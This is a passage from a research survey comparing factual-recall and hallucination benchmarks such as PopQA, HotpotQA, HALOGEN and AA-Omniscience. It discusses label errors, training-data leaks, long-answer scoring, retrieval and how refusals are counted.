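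Faulty gold answers also matter more for a stronger model, because they cause a larger share of its apparent errors. If a model makes 60 real mistakes and 25 of its correct answers are marked as hallucinations, 29% of its labeled hallucinations are correct answers. Even a perfect detector would then reach an AUROC of only about 0.85, assuming the wrong labels are unrelated to its scores.

The best models of 2026 recall far more facts than the small models used in most studies. In November 2025, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. The best models at launch scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*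 reported that only four of 40 models had a positive score. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released a version without the questions that had become too easy, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon leads on this version with a score of 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

These figures can't be converted into PopQA or HotpotQA scores because the questions are different, but they show that a 9-billion-parameter model's 22% on PopQA shouldn't be treated as typical of current systems. They also give further reason to doubt PopQA's 2022 finding on model size.

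### Test questions in the training data

The answers to PopQA's questions have been available to download since 2022, and those to HotpotQA's training and development questions since 2018. Companies train language models on huge collections of web text, which may include copies of these questions and answers. A model could then learn that "politician" follows "What is George Rankin's occupation?" without learning anything else about Rankin.

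Suppose a model has learned 40% of PopQA's facts from ordinary text and learns the answers to a fifth of the remaining questions from copies of the dataset. Its accuracy rises to 52% (0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60), but it would still get only 40% on new questions of the same kind. If most of the extra answers were about obscure subjects, a subject's popularity would also appear to affect accuracy less than it does. A model trained on copies of HotpotQA would have learned the final answers directly, so a correct reply would not show that it had combined two facts.

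Detectors could also be affected, because a probe trained on such a model might learn to recognise questions the model saw during training. That would help on PopQA but not on users' questions. It would add to the familiarity shortcut, since the wording of the question would be familiar as well as its subject.

One way to check for leaked questions is to compare models' scores on public and private questions from the same source. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models on AA-Omniscience v1.1. The public and private scores correlated at 0.991, and models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions. The average difference is more useful than the correlation, which could be just as high if leaks raised every model's public score by ten points. It shows no sign of a general problem, although it could hide a large gain for one or two models. It is also weak evidence about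 PopQA and HotpotQA, whose questions have had years longer to spread.

HotpotQA's test answers are private, and its development and test questions are random samples of the same hard questions, so a model that had learned leaked answers should do better on the development set than on the test set. PopQA has no hidden portion, but researchers can make new questions from Wikidata with the same templates and compare accuracy on the new and original questions at the same level of page views.

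Faulty gold answers can also reveal that a dataset leaked into a model's training text. A closed-book model is unlikely to answer "Buffalo" when asked for a river in the Mwabvi Wildlife Reserve unless its training text included HotpotQA. One such answer could be chance, but a model that reproduced many of the dataset's strange mistakes would almost certainly have learned them from the dataset. Leaks also add false negative labels, because a wrong answer that matches a wrong gold answer is labeled "correct".

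### From short answers to long ones

A single label works poorly for a long answer because most long answers mix true and false statements. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. If one false claim is enough to label the whole answer "hallucinated", the hallucination rate is 5% for answers with one claim, 23% for answers with five and 64% for answers with 20, even though the model's claims are equally accurate in all three cases. The label also does not show which claims are false.

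Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, instead split each answer into small units and checked them one by one. Their benchmark has 10,923 prompts for nine tasks, including biographies, scientific references and computer code. For one answer, the score is

hallucination score = unsupported claims / all claims,

and a model's score is the average over the prompts it did not refuse. A biography with one false claim out of 20 gets 0.05. The checks depend on the task. For code, a program looks up each imported package in Python's public index, while for summaries a language model decides whether the source text supports each claim. People agreed with the automatic verdicts on 91% of 100 claims from summaries, and on 83% of 100 replies about impossible historical meetings.

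GPT-4's hallucination score ranged from 4% to 86% depending on the task. The 14 models in the study are now old, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems. The more lasting result is that a model's rank on one task did not reliably predict its rank on another. Summaries and simplified texts gave similar rankings, as expected, since both tasks rely on a supplied text, but rankings on biographies only partly predicted those on the other tasks. A ranking of models on PopQA may therefore not hold for writing code or citing research.

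The causes of errors also vary. Ravichander and colleagues searched public training text for the facts behind some mistakes. The right information was often there when models gave the wrong university for a US senator, and so were many of the software package names that models had invented. PopQA's explanation, that models make errors on facts that are rare in their training text, does not fit these cases well.

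*When Models Lie, We Learn*, by Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), introduces PsiloQA, which is closer to PopQA and HotpotQA. GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages, and 24 models answered without seeing the passages. GPT-4o then compared each reply with the gold answer and the passage, and marked the words that were wrong. With the passage, it could check some added details that a short gold answer doesn't cover. Removing refusals and poorly formed questions left 63,792 training examples and 2,897 test examples. Most replies contain one marked section, usually of fewer than five words.

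Three people independently marked 100 of the English replies. The researchers measured agreement as the amount of text both sides marked divided by the amount at least one side marked. Agreement averaged 76.8% between pairs of people and was 71.0% between GPT-4o and the people's combined marks. Even people who agree that an answer is wrong can disagree about where the error begins and ends, so these labels are harder to get exactly right than a single label, though they give more information.

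Training on short answers only partly prepares a detector for long ones. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on either TriviaQA, which has short answers, or LongFact, which has long ones, and tested each probe on both. The probes trained on LongFact scored within 0.05 of the TriviaQA-trained probes on TriviaQA. But the TriviaQA-trained probes stayed about 0.10 behind on LongFact, however many training examples they had. Even the best probe for long answers caught only about 70% of the false names, dates and other entities at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the true ones.

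Short answers remain useful for this work because their labels are much easier to check. But a detector meant for long answers needs to be trained and tested on long answers. A short-answer test can overstate how well a detector will do on them. In the table above, semantic entropy scored 0.91 on TriviaQA and 0.72 on LongFact for the same 8B model.

### From memory to search

Many PopQA errors should disappear when a model can look up the subject. The large gain that Liu and colleagues measured on HotpotQA is close to the best case, because they gave the model paragraphs known to contain the evidence. A search engine may return a page about a different person with the same name, as happened to GPT-3 with Michael Shelley in the PopQA experiments.

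A model given a useful page can still contradict it, pick the wrong name from it or add something it does not support. Chen and colleagues had people label these errors in TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers that three models wrote from supplied passages. The annotators marked each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Sentences marked "contradicted" or "not mentioned" counted as unfaithful. About 35% of the answers were hallucinated by this standard. The rate in ordinary use should be lower, because the researchers chose questions for which one model's answer shared few words with the gold answer.

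TRIVIA+ labels measure faithfulness to the passage, so a TRIVIA+ label and a closed-book label for the same sentence can differ and both be correct.

A detector trained on closed-book errors may be of little use when the model is given a passage. When Goldshtein and colleagues moved GURI between closed-book questions and Natural Questions with a passage, its AUROC averaged 0.53, even with the same model. The simple confidence score got 0.59. The dataset changed too, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the passage. But GURI scored 0.73 between two closed-book datasets, which suggests that the passage was an important cause of the low score.

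These experiments give the model the text, so they don't test for mistakes in choosing what to search for and when to stop. Obeso and colleagues provide some evidence about a model that does its own searching. They used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label their data, and tested it on paraphrased Wikipedia passages with 904 inserted errors. It found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. Web access therefore did not guarantee a correct verdict, though checking a passage is a different task from answering a question, and newer models may do better.

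For a model with search, PopQA and HotpotQA are better for testing particular steps than for estimating how often users will see false statements. PopQA includes names shared by more than one subject, which can test whether a system finds the right one. HotpotQA's questions can test whether it finds both facts it needs.

### Newer question sets

Newer short-answer datasets are meant to fix some of the older ones' faults, especially in how they treat refusals. SimpleQA grades every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In tests by Obeso and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of SimpleQA's questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. When they stopped the model from answering whenever their probe gave a warning, its accuracy on the remaining questions rose, but a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers. A dataset without a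 separate class for refusals would not show this trade-off.

AA-Omniscience also separates refusals from errors. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a language-model agent produced the original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. The company says this method makes the questions precise and unambiguous, but the description does not include a human check like the one Vendrow and colleagues carried out on HotpotQA.

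| Dataset | Questions | How its creators made or checked the answers | Refusals | Recent closed-book score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (2022) | 14,267 | Took them from Wikidata, with no reported check of each one | Usually counted as wrong | 22.4% correct, Qwen3.5-9B (2026) |
| HotpotQA (2018) | 112,779 | Crowd workers wrote them, and others re-answered 1,000 | Usually counted as wrong | 37.8% correct, Qwen3.5-9B on 500 questions (2026) |
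| AA-Omniscience (2025) | 6,000 at launch, fewer in v1.1 | A language-model agent drew them from published sources | A separate outcome with no penalty | 68% correct, Claude Fable 5.1 (October 2026) |

The last column shows how differently researchers use the datasets. It cannot show which one is harder, because the models are not the same.

AA-Omniscience's results show how much the treatment of refusals can matter. Its hallucination rate is the share of a model's non-correct replies that are wrong answers rather than refusals or partial answers. If the overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which fits the company's description, the published figures for two leading models imply roughly this breakdown:

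| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused or partly right | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

(The second row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

Many PopQA studies label everything except a correct answer as hallucinated. By that measure, Fable would have a hallucination rate of 32% and Carbon one of 41%, even though Fable gave more than four times as many wrong answers. The hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis reports is also misleading by itself. In June 2026, the lowest rate it listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only a billion parameters. A model this small is unlikely to have memorised many difficult facts, so it presumably declined to answer most of the questions. Studies need to report accuracy and the number of wrong answers together.

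AA-Omniscience is a better choice than PopQA or HotpotQA for comparing how reliably current models recall facts, but the older datasets are often more useful for studying why models make mistakes. PopQA's page views and relations let researchers control for popularity and other shortcuts. Researchers can't do this with a private question set because they don't have access to the questions and so can't run their own detectors on them.

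HotpotQA's main advantage is that it labels the facts that support each answer. Researchers can give a model both paragraphs containing those facts, only one, or neither, to check whether the model lacked a fact or failed to combine two.

The older datasets can also suit small models better. If a model gets nearly every question in a difficult new dataset wrong, the AUROC is very uncertain because there are so few correct answers. HotpotQA gives a model like Qwen3.5-9B a more even mix of right and wrong answers, although some of the right ones will be guesses.
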